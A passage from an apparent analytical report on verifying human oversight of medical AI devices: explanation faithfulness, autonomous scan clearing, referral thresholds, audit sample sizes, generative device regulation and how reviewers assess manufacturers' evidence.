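In contrast, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (Rudin, 2019) recommends building models that people can read directly. Rudin argues that a separate explanation cannot match a complex model perfectly without being the model itself, so it must be wrong in some cases, and users cannot tell which. She also disputes the common belief that directly readable models have to be less accurate. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for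 Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) also lists inherently transparent models among the promising approaches.

This solves the problem of faithfulness, at least for a model that is simple throughout. It suits the deterioration predictor, which uses a limited number of measurements that already have medical meaning. A manufacturer that chooses a complex model for such a task should have to show what patients gain from it. X-rays are harder because individual pixels mean nothing to a doctor. One compromise is a model that first detects concepts such as "visible lung edge" and then combines them in a readable way, but the detection step is still opaque.

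An interpretable model can also mislead its users. In a study with six clinicians, explanations based on concepts and typical examples made them more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions. In another study, ten clinicians followed the AI's advice 86% of the time in cases the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. The format of the explanation made no difference. Both studies are small, but they give a manufacturer no reason to skip the seeded-error test just because its model is interpretable.

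Others defend explanations because they help people find faults. Petersen and colleagues list several faults worth finding, including a hip-fracture model that relied mainly on patient traits and hospital processes, and a melanoma model that reacted to surgical skin markings. Explanations seem better suited to this work than to use at the bedside. A doctor sees one heat map at a time and has a few seconds for it, while an engineer can examine 500 heat maps from false positives, notice that many cover a drain or a pen mark, and test whether the object caused the error by removing it.

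Explanations could also help people contest a decision, which is the purpose of the EU's limited legal right to an explanation. An unfaithful explanation would defeat that purpose, because a patient might disprove the stated reason without addressing the real one. Counterfactual explanations have the advantage that they can be tested directly. If a triage program's explanation is that a patient would have ranked as urgent with a heart rate above 120, anyone with access to the program can enter 121 and see whether the ranking changes to urgent.

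The remaining defence of explanations is that they show respect. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (2026) argues that explanations preserve clinicians' discretion and help clinicians explain results to patients. Trials of diagnostic accuracy cannot refute this defence, since a patient may be owed an account of a decision even if the account does not improve the diagnosis. But it is hard to see how a false account shows respect, so this defence makes faithfulness more important. Until a manufacturer can demonstrate that its device's explanations are faithful, an honest statement of what the device measures and how often it is wrong would serve patients better.

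### What a manufacturer can claim after each test

| Test passed | Legitimate claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | The explanation depends on what the model learned | It describes the model's reasons correctly |
| Planted shortcut | The method revealed this shortcut in a copy of the model | It would reveal any shortcut |
| Deletion, compared with random deletion | In the tested images, the marked regions affected the output more than random ones | The map shows everything that mattered, or what the model found there |
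| Small input changes | Similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations | The explanations are correct |
| Overlap with experts | The marked area usually matches where radiologists see the disease | The model used the same evidence as the radiologists |
| Comprehension tasks | Clinicians like those tested interpret the explanation correctly | They will use it to catch errors |
| Removal and hint tests on written reasons | The tested findings and cues affected the answers in the way that the reasons described | The text is a full account of how the answer arose |
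| User study with correct and wrong outputs | These clinicians rejected more wrong outputs with the explanation, without rejecting more correct ones | Other users will benefit as much, or the benefit will survive a change of model |

The instructions for use should not claim more than the middle column supports. A manufacturer that has run none of these tests can still say that the software "highlights image regions associated with its output" or "generates a text that supports its suggestion". It should not tell doctors that the display shows why the device reached its result, and it should not list the explanation in its risk file as a protection against over-reliance.

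## Verifying oversight when no clinician reviews every output

A seeded-error test depends on a clinician looking at each output. Some devices remove that step because they report normal scans by themselves, diagnose eye disease in clinics that have no eye specialist, or write more text than any doctor could check. People can still oversee these devices at other points in the process.

| Form of oversight | What people do | What an assessor should verify |
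|---|---|---|
| Case review | A clinician looks at every output before it affects a patient | How many wrong outputs clinicians catch |
| Referral | The device handles the cases it scores as clear and sends the rest to a clinician | How many ill patients it fails to refer |
| Audit | People check samples, logs and patients' outcomes, and can restrict or stop the device | How soon they would notice that the device had become worse |

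A device that clears scans by itself needs both referral and audits. Referral protects only the patients whom the device refers. An audit can protect later patients, but it often comes too late for the patient whose scan was misread.

### A prostate MRI pathway that clears some scans

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) applies the two EU laws to software that looks for prostate cancer on MRI scans. Its example uses PI-CAI, a research system, and sorts scans into three groups. If the software is highly confident that a scan shows no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis. Less certain negatives and suspected cancers go to a radiologist. The paper cites an estimate that this kind of triage cuts radiologists' workload by 12.5%.

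This is a legal analysis, and the team collected no clinical data. It grouped the duties that apply after sale into ten categories. One of them, which only the MDR contains, requires manufacturers to report rising trends in minor incidents. From these duties the team derives several kinds of monitoring:

- The system logs each output with its confidence score, the model version, the scanner settings and any override.
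- Radiologists read a random share of the cleared scans.
- MRI operators flag poor images, which then go to a radiologist.
- Urologists and pathologists report significant cancers that the software missed.
- If missed cancers cluster, the hospital reports a suspected serious incident, and it may have to stop automatic clearing for the affected scanner settings.

Feedback from pathologists is a limited check for missed cancers, because a man whose scan the software clears will often not have a biopsy, so no pathologist sees his tissue. Many prostate cancers also grow slowly, so a miss may take years to surface. Random reading is the only item on the list likely to find misses early, but Shojaei and colleagues do not say how large the sample should be.

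They argue that nobody needs to read every cleared scan if these safeguards exist and the software rules out cancer about as well as expert radiologists. The evidence for prostate MRI is unusually good. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* describes a study that compared AI with 62 radiologists from 45 centres, but the review recommends planning for supervised use, which is more cautious than letting the software issue final diagnoses.

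### Setting and testing the referral threshold

The manufacturer has to decide how certain a prediction must be before the software clears a scan. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* describes setting a threshold on a measure of the model's uncertainty. One common way to measure uncertainty is to train several copies of a model and check how far their scores differ. A simpler rule is to clear every scan with a predicted risk below a set figure.

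The table shows an invented set of 1,000 scans, 300 of them with significant cancer.

| Clear the scan if predicted risk is below | Scans cleared | Cancers among them | Cancers referred | Cleared patients with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 120 | 1 | 99.7% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 300 | 6 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 450 | 18 | 94.0% | 4.0% |

The manufacturer should decide how many missed cancers are acceptable before it looks at such a table, because the extra workload saved in the bottom row is tempting. It should then fix the threshold and test it on scans that weren't used to choose it. The test also has to be large. One cancer among 120 cleared scans is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.6%, so these figures can't show that even the strictest threshold meets a 4% limit.

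A threshold can also fail when images from one type of scanner receive unusually low scores, as the Philips mammograms did in the earlier study. The manufacturer should therefore report the figures in the last column separately for each type of scanner.

### When the device is confident and wrong

A referral rule catches only errors with uncertain scores. Suppose the model misjudges 20 cancers and 15 of them have uncertain scores. A radiologist will see those 15, and the other five patients will receive a normal report. A stricter threshold may not help those five patients, because their scores could be among the lowest in the set. Agreement between several copies of the model also proves little if they all learned from the same flawed data.

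Good average calibration doesn't rule this out either, so testers need to look for confident errors directly. A radiologist can review the missed cancers, starting with those the software cleared most confidently, and look for a common cause. Testers can also submit scans that the software should refer, such as ones with a missing image sequence or distortion from a hip implant, and count how many it clears. If it clears none of 300, the true rate at which it clears scans like those is probably below 1%.

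Some referral rules do not need a confidence score. For example, the manufacturer could program the device to refer every patient with previous prostate surgery to a radiologist. An engineer can verify such a rule on a test bench, and it works even when the model's confidence scores are inaccurate.

The clinicians who read the referred scans still need a seeded-error test, because they know that the software did not clear these patients. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) warn that software with a cautious threshold refers many healthy people, which could bias readers and lead to unnecessary investigations.

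### Devices that already work without a specialist

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. A primary care clinic can act on its result without an eye specialist reading the images. The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. A specialist examines the patients it refers and can catch false alarms, but disease it misses may go undetected until the next screening.

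Oxipit's ChestLink does something similar for adult chest X-rays. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* explains that ChestLink signs off normal X-rays without a radiologist and sends all others to the radiologists' worklist. It is certified in Europe under MDR class IIb, whereas Shojaei and colleagues put their prostate software in class III, the highest. A missed lung cancer can also kill, so it is not obvious why the two devices should be in different classes.

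Before certification, ChestLink processed more than 500,000 X-rays in supervised pilots. Oxipit's chief executive said that ChestLink's 99% sensitivity had meant "zero clinically relevant errors" at those sites. The strength of this manufacturer's claim depends on how thoroughly anyone checked for errors.

The way hospitals introduce the device is more reassuring. According to *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement*, ChestLink first runs on a hospital's past images to find out what share it could safely automate. Radiologists and Oxipit's medical staff then check its live reports before it reports alone.

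For a later Finnish study of 9,579 past X-rays from primary care, Oxipit reports a sensitivity of 99.8%, a specificity of 36.4% and no missed critical findings. These figures imply that the software cleared about 1,700 X-rays, of which roughly ten (0.6%) were abnormal. That is three times the 0.2% a reader might infer from the sensitivity.

The gap between those two percentages can be much larger. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays. The table uses its counts for three of them.

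| Study | X-rays that were abnormal | Abnormal X-rays that the software flagged | All X-rays cleared | Cleared X-rays that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, hospital patients | 72% | 99.1% | 8.5% | 7.7% (10 of 130) |
| India, general population | 0.3% | 66.7% | 99.8% | 0.1% (1,011 of 1,010,825) |
| Moscow, general population | 45% | 99.9% | 54.8% | 0.1% (290 of 315,491) |

An assessor needs to know both the percentage of abnormal X-rays that the software misses and the percentage of cleared X-rays that are abnormal. The Indian software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but only one in 1,000 of the X-rays it cleared was abnormal, because almost everybody was healthy. The Danish software missed fewer than 1% of the abnormal X-rays, but it cleared so few X-rays that one in 13 of them was abnormal.

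Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice. Much of the apparent support for this comes from the Moscow result, which the reviewers' own programme produced. That result includes no false alarms among more than half a million X-rays, and implies that 45% of people at preventive check-ups had an abnormal X-ray, although the review gives 1% to 20% as the usual range. Perhaps the programme counted every X-ray that the software didn't clear as truly abnormal. Its specificity of 100% is not credible without a better explanation.

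### Auditing scans that nobody has read

Hospitals often find reporting errors when a second radiologist disagrees with the first. Nash and colleagues point out that these discrepancy audits are impossible if no radiologist wrote the report. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared X-rays, because staff report too few adverse events for a hospital to rely on those reports.

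Suppose a device clears 10,000 scans and 0.2% of them, or 20, are misses. A random 5% audit covers 500 scans and should find one miss on average. The chance that it finds none is

(1 − 0.002)^500 ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. The table also shows what would happen if the miss rate tripled, perhaps after a scanner upgrade.

| Scans in the audit | Expected misses at 0.2% | Chance of finding none at 0.2% | Chance of finding none at 0.6% |
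|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 37% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 1,500 | 3 | 5% | Under 0.1% |

A clean audit of 500 scans is therefore poor evidence that the device is safe. Finding one miss is little more informative, since the true miss rate could still be anything up to about 1.1%. The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every miss. If radiologists notice only 70% of misses, the chance of a clean audit at the original rate rises to 50%.

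The hospital should decide in advance what audit result would make it stop automatic clearing. If it stops after four misses in 500 scans, it will wrongly stop a device with a 0.2% miss rate in about 2% of audits. If that miss rate triples, it will stop the device in only about 35% of audits. Stopping after fewer misses would catch more faulty devices but also interrupt more good ones. Manufacturers could ease this trade-off by pooling audits from many hospitals, although pooling can hide a fault at one of them.

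Auditors who know that the software cleared a scan will expect it to be normal. Hospitals can avoid this by mixing unlabelled audit scans into the ordinary worklist. This also helps with Nash and colleagues' concern that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays may lose their sense of what a normal one looks like.

Software can make the search more efficient. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a system that compared 25,104 X-rays with the reports radiologists had already written. It found discrepancies in 5,289. An external radiologist narrowed these to 47, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 relevant misses, including six collapsed lungs. A random sample of 5,289 would have contained about seven of the 35. However, nobody reread the X-rays without a discrepancy, so the number of findings that both the radiologists and the software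 missed is unknown.

A hospital could use a second model in the same way to check a device that clears scans. It should still have clinicians review a random sample of those scans, because both models can miss the same abnormality.

### Whether the law requires a person in each decision

*Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* argues that the AI Act does not accept autonomous medical AI and requires close, permanent human supervision, including verification of results. If this strict reading is right, a hospital cannot lawfully let software issue a final report once the high-risk rules apply.

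The wording of Article 14 fits better with the view of Shojaei and colleagues that oversight should match the system's intended autonomy. If a person had to approve every output, there would be little reason to tie oversight measures to a system's level of autonomy, as the article does. Article 14 also generally requires two people to confirm each match made by systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, so the legislators could have required case-by-case confirmation for medical devices but did not.

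The one good argument left for the strict view is that overseers must be able to disregard or override an output, and nobody can override a report they have never seen. This is partly answered by the fact that the doctor who ordered the X-ray does see the report and, in the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose, can ask a radiologist to look at the image. An assessor can test this by submitting such requests and timing the replies, since a reply that takes three days gives an emergency doctor no real way to override the report.

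Proportionate oversight should not mean less oversight for more autonomous devices. Shojaei and colleagues say that their software needs stricter local monitoring because it is semi-autonomous. On this reading, a manufacturer that removes the radiologist has to replace the protection the radiologist provided with a tested threshold and an audit that can detect failure.

Other laws can still require human involvement. Nash and colleagues explain that British rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the report, which makes autonomous X-ray reporting illegal in the UK. Those rules cover ionising radiation, so they would not stop software from clearing MRI scans on its own. Data protection law may also require hospitals to let patients opt out of fully automated decisions.

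There is also a medical reason for the signature. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and software that processes only the image cannot take the patient's smoking history or symptoms into account.

### Text that nobody can check in full

An X-ray tool that either flags an image or doesn't has two possible outputs, but a program that writes discharge summaries can produce a different text each time, and several of them may be acceptable. Its inputs also vary widely. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient can occur in more than a million combinations, and a real record contains far more than twenty. A test set of 1,000 cases covers a tiny part of this range, and testers cannot easily tell which untested cases the program would handle badly.

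The FDA acknowledges in its August 2026 discussion paper that the range may be "too large for such testing to be practical" (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a generative AI-enabled device can also change whenever someone alters the model, the prompts, the sources it searches or its safety filters.

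A fixed test set can still help detect changes, although good results can't prove that the device is safe. If the manufacturer runs the same 500 cases every week, a sudden shift in the results shows that something has changed.

Narrowing the device's use makes testing easier. A program that only copies a patient's current medicines from the pharmacy record into a letter has a correct answer for each patient, so engineers can test it much like ordinary software. UpDoc similarly leaves insulin doses to a fixed algorithm. Testers should also check that the limit works in practice by asking the device for things outside its intended purpose and counting how often it complies.

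Clinician sign-off is the most familiar safeguard, but it fails when there is too much text to check. If a ward doctor discharges 12 patients in a day and each record has 40 pages, checking every summary against its record at a minute per page would take eight hours. The doctor will probably read only the summary, which can reveal an odd sentence but not a missing allergy. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes a doctors' defence organisation welcoming the UK Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink", blamed for risks they cannot realistically manage.

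Automated checks can take over some of the doctor's checking. Software can confirm that every dose in a summary also appears in the record, and that every recorded allergy appears in the summary. Testers can insert known errors and count how many the check stops. The errors that pass the check are likely to be subtle ones, which the doctor is also more likely to miss, so testers should not estimate the combined miss rate by multiplying the miss rates of the separate safeguards. For example, if 1% of summaries contain a serious error and the check stops 80% of those, 0.2% of summaries still reach the doctor with an error. A doctor who catches 60% of errors overall would probably catch a smaller share of these, leaving more than the 0.08% that multiplication gives.

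Reviewers then compare a sample of the final summaries with the full records to estimate how many serious errors remain. If 1% of summaries are seriously wrong, reviewers need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At a rate of 0.1%, they need to check about 3,000.

### Where the FDA and the MHRA stand in late 2026

The FDA has no settled policy for generative devices. Its discussion paper would sort their functions by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Lenz, the autonomy scale runs from providing information that doesn't direct anyone, through acting under a professional's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. After benchmark tests, manufacturers might run the device silently on real patients' data, try it on people acting as patients, or conduct a clinical study.

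The paper also asks whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for stronger monitoring afterwards, such as repeated benchmarks and clinicians' review of sampled outputs. Lenz notes that the agency has been reluctant to make this trade. The audit figures above suggest caution, because detecting a rare but serious error may require reviewing thousands of outputs.

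Two gaps make the proposal hard to use for now. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. Lenz observes that the agency also does not explain how manufacturers should derive acceptance criteria for outputs that vary.

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses with widely differing advice. Covington thinks formal policy could take several months or years.

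The UK government accepted all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations, including staged authorisation, in October 2026, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). The MHRA is already trying out parts of the approach in its AI Airlock, a programme for testing AI devices under the regulator's supervision. Accepting the recommendations does not itself change the law on devices or medical radiation.

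The Commission also considered agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* reports the Commission's proposal that agents should have to perform well over time before they take on more complex work, much as health professionals do. Unlike a junior doctor, an agent can change overnight if its supplier replaces the model, so any permission it is given should cover only the tested version.

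## Judging the manufacturer's evidence before approval

A reviewer at a notified body or regulator rarely sees a device in use. The reviewer has to judge from the documents and test results the manufacturer submits whether clinicians will understand the device and catch its errors.

### What the documents should contain

Annex IV of the AI Act requires the technical file to include an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A manufacturer could write the assessment as a single paragraph of reasoning, so the reviewer should ask for the results behind it.

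| Subject | Technical file | Instructions for use | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Analysis of the emergency department's workflow and its hazards | Adults, frontal X-rays only; a doctor reads every image | The same limits |
| Accuracy | Protocol dated before the study; result for each image | Sensitivity and specificity with intervals, by scanner and patient group | The main figures and the number of positive cases |
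| Limits | A radiologist's review of the missed cases | How often the tool misses small collapses | The most serious limits |
| Oversight | Seeded-error results for each doctor and image | What to do when there is no flag; how to switch the tool off | Number of doctors tested, and their detection rates with and without the tool |
| Explanation | Results of faithfulness tests | What the heat map marks, and what it cannot show | Which tests the manufacturer ran |

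The last column goes beyond what the law requires. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, so an X-ray tool in class IIa or IIb does not need one. Most FDA-authorised devices have a public summary, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

A reviewer can quickly probe a manufacturer's file by following one claim through it. If the risk file relies on a doctor reading every image, the instructions should require doctors to do so, the user study should have tested doctors who did, and the sales brochure should not present the device as a way to avoid reading them all.

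### The FDA's draft guidance and model cards

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices gives the most detailed official advice on these documents. The FDA asks manufacturers to show reviewers the user interface through pictures, sample reports, a video or a description of each step. A manufacturer that relies on the interface to control a risk should put the evidence that it does so in a separate part of the submission.

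The FDA recommends that the labelling, which includes the instructions, explain what the output means, how much of the work the device automates, and how it performs in important groups. It also wants manufacturers to disclose limits too mild for a formal warning, such as a training set with few examples of a rare form of a disease. If a hospital can change the alert threshold, users should be able to tell which setting is active. Even simple inputs may need a definition, because a hospital might record self-reported sex in a field where the manufacturer expects sex at birth.

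The FDA also suggests a model card, a short structured description of a model's characteristics, performance and limits. The card is optional and has no fixed format. On a screen, readers should ideally be able to open one part at a time.

The FDA supports model cards by citing research in which they increased users' trust and understanding. It also reports that suitable information about a device more than doubled people's willingness to use it. Understanding is a good aim, but trust and willingness are poor measures of whether a card works. A card for an unreliable device ought to make doctors less willing to use the device, so a reviewer should check whether readers of the card could tell a good device from a bad one.

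The draft's list of contents for the public summary covers the type of model, its limits, the data, the uncertainty of its predictions and plans for updates, but not studies with users. A manufacturer could therefore follow the whole list without telling the public whether doctors catch the device's errors.

The FDA had not published the final guidance by early December 2026. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* listed the guidance among documents to publish "as resources permit". In April, Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, said the centre still planned to issue it, MedTech Dive reported. On 1 October the agency made it a top priority for the next 12 months, as Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

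The scope of the FDA's draft AI guidance may change. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* reports that the agency had received 48 submissions by the April 2025 deadline, some of which questioned whether the guidance should cover all AI or only the more advanced types. The FDA has finished a related document on what manufacturers should submit about human factors, and its *CDRH New* (2026) lists a public session on that document in July. Until the AI guidance is final, reviewers can draw good questions from the draft, but they can't treat it as a rule. Even the final version will contain only recommendations.

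### Testing whether clinicians understand the instructions

In an appendix to the draft, the FDA says that a usability evaluation should show that users can find important information and apply it in real clinical decisions. A quiz taken with the manual open tests only part of this, because a doctor in an emergency department at night probably has only the screen and what they remember from training.

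A test for the collapsed-lung tool could give doctors the usual training, wait two weeks, and then present short tasks on the real interface:

- The tool shows no flag on a breathless patient's X-ray. What does that rule out?
- The patient was lying down when the X-ray was taken. How does this affect the result?
- The tool has flagged an image. Out of 100 such flags, about how many are correct?
- The screen has frozen. How do you switch the tool off, and what happens to the queue?

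The third question is the hardest because the answer depends on how common the condition is. If the device has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and 2% of patients have a collapsed lung, the answer is about 48 out of every 100 patients flagged. If many doctors answer "98", the manufacturer could rewrite the instructions to give the 48 directly and test the new version on a different group of doctors.

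The number of doctors tested also matters. A typical usability test with 15 participants has a 79% chance of revealing a misunderstanding that affects one user in ten, which is useful during design. But it is weak evidence of success, because even if all 15 pass, the true pass rate could still be as low as 82%. To support a claim that at least 90% of doctors understand the instructions, a manufacturer would need 29 out of 29 to pass, or 45 out of 46.

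Such a small test can also reject good instructions. If 97% of doctors would understand them, there is a 59% chance that at least one of 29 will misunderstand them. A manufacturer that is confident in its instructions should therefore choose a larger test that permits a few failures.

Understanding doesn't guarantee good oversight, as shown by the doctors who followed wrong advice after 20 hours of AI training. The FDA similarly says that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

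### What 519 public summaries contain

Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, examined how much evidence of trustworthiness reaches the public. They downloaded 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 and searched them by computer for words such as "usability", "bias" and "explainability". Seven researchers then used the six principles of the FUTURE-AI guideline to check whether each match was real evidence or just a mention. They excluded 586 summaries with no relevant evidence and analysed the other 519.

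The last column of the table assumes that the excluded summaries had nothing to count.

| Principle | Examples of what counted | Share of the 519 | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, handling of missing data | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | Tests at several hospitals or on outside data | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | User tests, clinicians' feedback | 26.2% | 12.3% |
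| Fairness | Results by patient group | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | Logs, records of data and model versions | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Explainability | Heat maps, highlighted regions | 3.5% | 1.6% |

No summary covered all six principles, and only three (0.6%) covered five. Of the 519 summaries, 128 had no evidence for any principle, which is puzzling because the team had already excluded summaries for that reason. Counting the excluded summaries and these 128 together, about 65% of all the summaries had none.

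The study had no separate category for human oversight. The share for usability, the closest category, fell from 36.2% in 2021 to 16.2% in 2025, while the share for fairness rose from 12.8% to 33.5%. The usability figures may overstate manufacturers' evidence. The researchers meant to separate evidence about AI from general references to usability standards, but they report that much of what they found concerned compliance with those standards. Few summaries described how clinicians interacted with the AI.

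Salih and colleagues, who had no access to confidential submissions, warn against treating evidence missing from a public summary as proof of non-compliance. A manufacturer may have run a good user study and left it out because nobody asked for it. Most of these summaries also predate the FDA's draft guidance.

It is just as easy to read too much into the evidence a summary does contain. The researchers recorded only whether evidence was present, so a device with a heat map could count towards explainability even if nobody had tested whether the map reflected how the model reached its output. The study is therefore a good measure of what hospitals can learn from public documents, but it does not reliably measure how safe the devices are.

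A reviewer has the full file and can ask for whatever is missing. The researchers want every summary to include a standard section on trustworthiness, which would make devices easier to compare. But if manufacturers only had to state whether they had considered usability, they would soon all say yes in their summaries. The section should require them to report how many users they tested, how many wrong outputs those users saw, and what share of those outputs the users rejected.

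### When a checklist is enough

Checklists cost less than experiments but are less informative. Langer and colleagues point out that a checklist also has no natural end, because an auditor can always add a more specific item, such as the maximum length of an oversight shift. Experiments are similarly open-ended, because one study seldom settles a general question, such as which sort of explanation helps overseers. Standards may therefore have to rely on analyses that combine many studies.

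Under the scheme below, a reviewer should ask two questions about each safeguard separately: does it depend on what a person understands or decides, and how much harm would follow if it failed? Langer and colleagues instead suggest waiting for an unclear checklist result.

This scheme combines Langer and colleagues' two methods, the AI Act's rule that oversight should match the risk, and the scales of independence and harm that Arnold & Porter report from the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI. No regulator has adopted it.

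| The safeguard works if | Minor or reversible harm | Serious harm that someone would probably prevent in time | Serious harm that nobody else is likely to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device behaves as specified | Inspection | Inspection and a bench test | Inspection and a bench test that an independent tester repeats |
| A person finds, understands or operates something | Inspection of the screen and instructions | Usability test | Usability test large enough to support a pass rate |
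| A person recognises that an output is wrong | Usability test that includes wrong outputs | Small comparative study | Comparative study with a margin fixed in advance |

A comparative study here means a seeded-error test in which clinicians work with and without the device. A new study may be unnecessary if the manufacturer already has one on the same version, with similar users and workload.

In some circumstances, a safeguard should move one column to the right. The FDA's draft lists several that make outputs harder to interpret: users have little training in reading them, decisions are urgent, the model has no evident biological basis, or the model changes through repeated updates.

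The middle column is the easiest to abuse. A manufacturer can nearly always name somebody who might catch a mistake later, such as a consultant who reviews the X-rays the next morning. The reviewer should ask how often that person catches such mistakes and whether they do so before the patient is harmed. If there are no figures to show this, the safeguard belongs in the right-hand column.

### Applying the scheme to the chest X-ray tool

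| Safeguard | Evidence needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged images carry the words "No flag: read as usual" | Inspection | The words are either there or not |
| The software refuses children's X-rays and side views | Bench test, repeated independently | No doctor has to notice anything |
| The tool stops within 10 seconds of a command | Bench test | A timer settles it |
| Doctors know how to stop the tool | Usability test | They must find and use the control |
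| Doctors know that "no flag" does not rule out a collapsed lung | Usability test with at least 46 doctors | A misunderstanding could send an ill patient home |
| Doctors still find the collapsed lungs that the tool misses | Comparative study with the 5-point margin | Nobody may look again before the patient leaves |
| Doctors reject false flags | Wrong flags added to the same comparative study | A needless chest drain can injure the patient, but a second doctor may object first |
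| The heat map helps doctors reject false flags | A further group that sees flags without the map | The manufacturer needs this only if it makes the claim |

Most of these items need no experiment. A reviewer could settle the first three in a day, and one session with 46 doctors could cover both usability tests. Only the comparative study is expensive, and meeting the other requirements does not justify waiving it.

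A manufacturer can also change the device or its description so that it needs less evidence. It would avoid the extra group in the study if it dropped the heat map or described the map only as marking regions associated with the output. It could reduce the evidence needed on missed cases only if the hospital guaranteed a prompt second reading by someone who had not seen the tool's output, and could show that this also happened at night.

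### What regulators need from a test

A test can be good research and still be little use to a regulator, who has to reach a decision and defend it.

| Need | Methods that mostly meet it | Methods that do not, or not yet |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold fixed in advance | Accuracy tests; comparative studies with a stated margin | Faithfulness tests, which have no accepted pass mark |
| Known error rates | Accuracy tests and comparative studies of a planned size | Checklists |
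| Repeatability | Bench tests on stored data | Checklists that rely on an auditor's opinion; small user studies |
| Resistance to gaming | Accuracy tests on data that the developers have never seen | Checklists; quizzes for which users can prepare |
| Affordable size | Inspection, bench tests, usability tests | Comparative studies of rare errors |
| Results that carry over to other hospitals | Accuracy tests at several hospitals, in part | User studies at one hospital |

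A threshold means little unless the result clears it with some certainty. The FDA recommends that manufacturers set criteria in advance and justify them clinically, and it does not generally accept a main analysis based on the observed figure alone. Suppose the tool must find at least 90% of collapsed lungs. It passes if it finds 193 of 203, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 91% to 97%, but fails if it finds 94 of 100, because the interval starts at 88%.

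A test's error rates are the chance that it passes a bad device and the chance that it fails a good one. Statisticians can calculate both for a comparative study, but nobody knows how often a device with poor oversight gets every box on a checklist ticked. A regulator could find out by completing the checklist for 20 or 30 devices that already have seeded-error results and checking whether devices with more ticks had better results.

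User studies are less repeatable than their precise figures make them look. The study of the collapsed-lung tool has an 80% chance of passing a tool that does not affect doctors' detection rate. Two laboratories that each ran it on such a tool would reach opposite verdicts about 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Raising the chance of passing to 90% would reduce disagreement to 18%, but would require about 1,766 readings in each condition instead of 1,317.

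A manufacturer could game a comparative study by recruiting unusually careful doctors, picking missed cases that are easy to see, or running the study several times and submitting the best result. The reviewer can make this harder by approving the protocol beforehand, asking for a list of every study the company started, and drawing the images at random from all the known errors. The FDA's draft also recommends that the experts who set the reference diagnosis never see the device's output.

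Existing methods are least able to show that a study's results will hold at other hospitals, even when the study includes doctors from several. The reviewer can limit the approval to conditions like those in the study, or require the manufacturer to collect further evidence after release.

### Reviewers' time and expertise

The FDA authorised 86 AI devices in the second quarter of 2026, 59 of them in radiology, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*. In 2025 it cleared at least 255 radiology devices, about five a week, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Most went through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The median standard 510(k) application took 170.5 days in the second quarter, but this elapsed time does not measure how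 many hours anyone spent on the evidence about users.

Device reviewers may lack the skills to interpret that evidence. Langer and colleagues argue that planning and interpreting empirical tests of oversight requires training in psychology or human-computer interaction. A software engineer can confirm that a stop button works, but may not notice that every doctor in a study read the unaided images first. European notified bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 2028, so they may compete for the same few specialists.

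Reviewers can save time by getting involved early. The FDA lets manufacturers discuss a study plan before they run it, and even a short discussion can prevent an unusable study. Notified bodies have less freedom here because the MDR bars them from providing consultancy to the manufacturers they assess. They could instead publish the questions they ask about every user study, or share a small panel of specialists.

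Later on, the best use of limited time is probably to examine one serious hazard thoroughly rather than every hazard briefly. With the results for each doctor and image, a statistician could recalculate the main figure in an afternoon. If the new figure doesn't match the report, the rest of the file is worth checking more closely.

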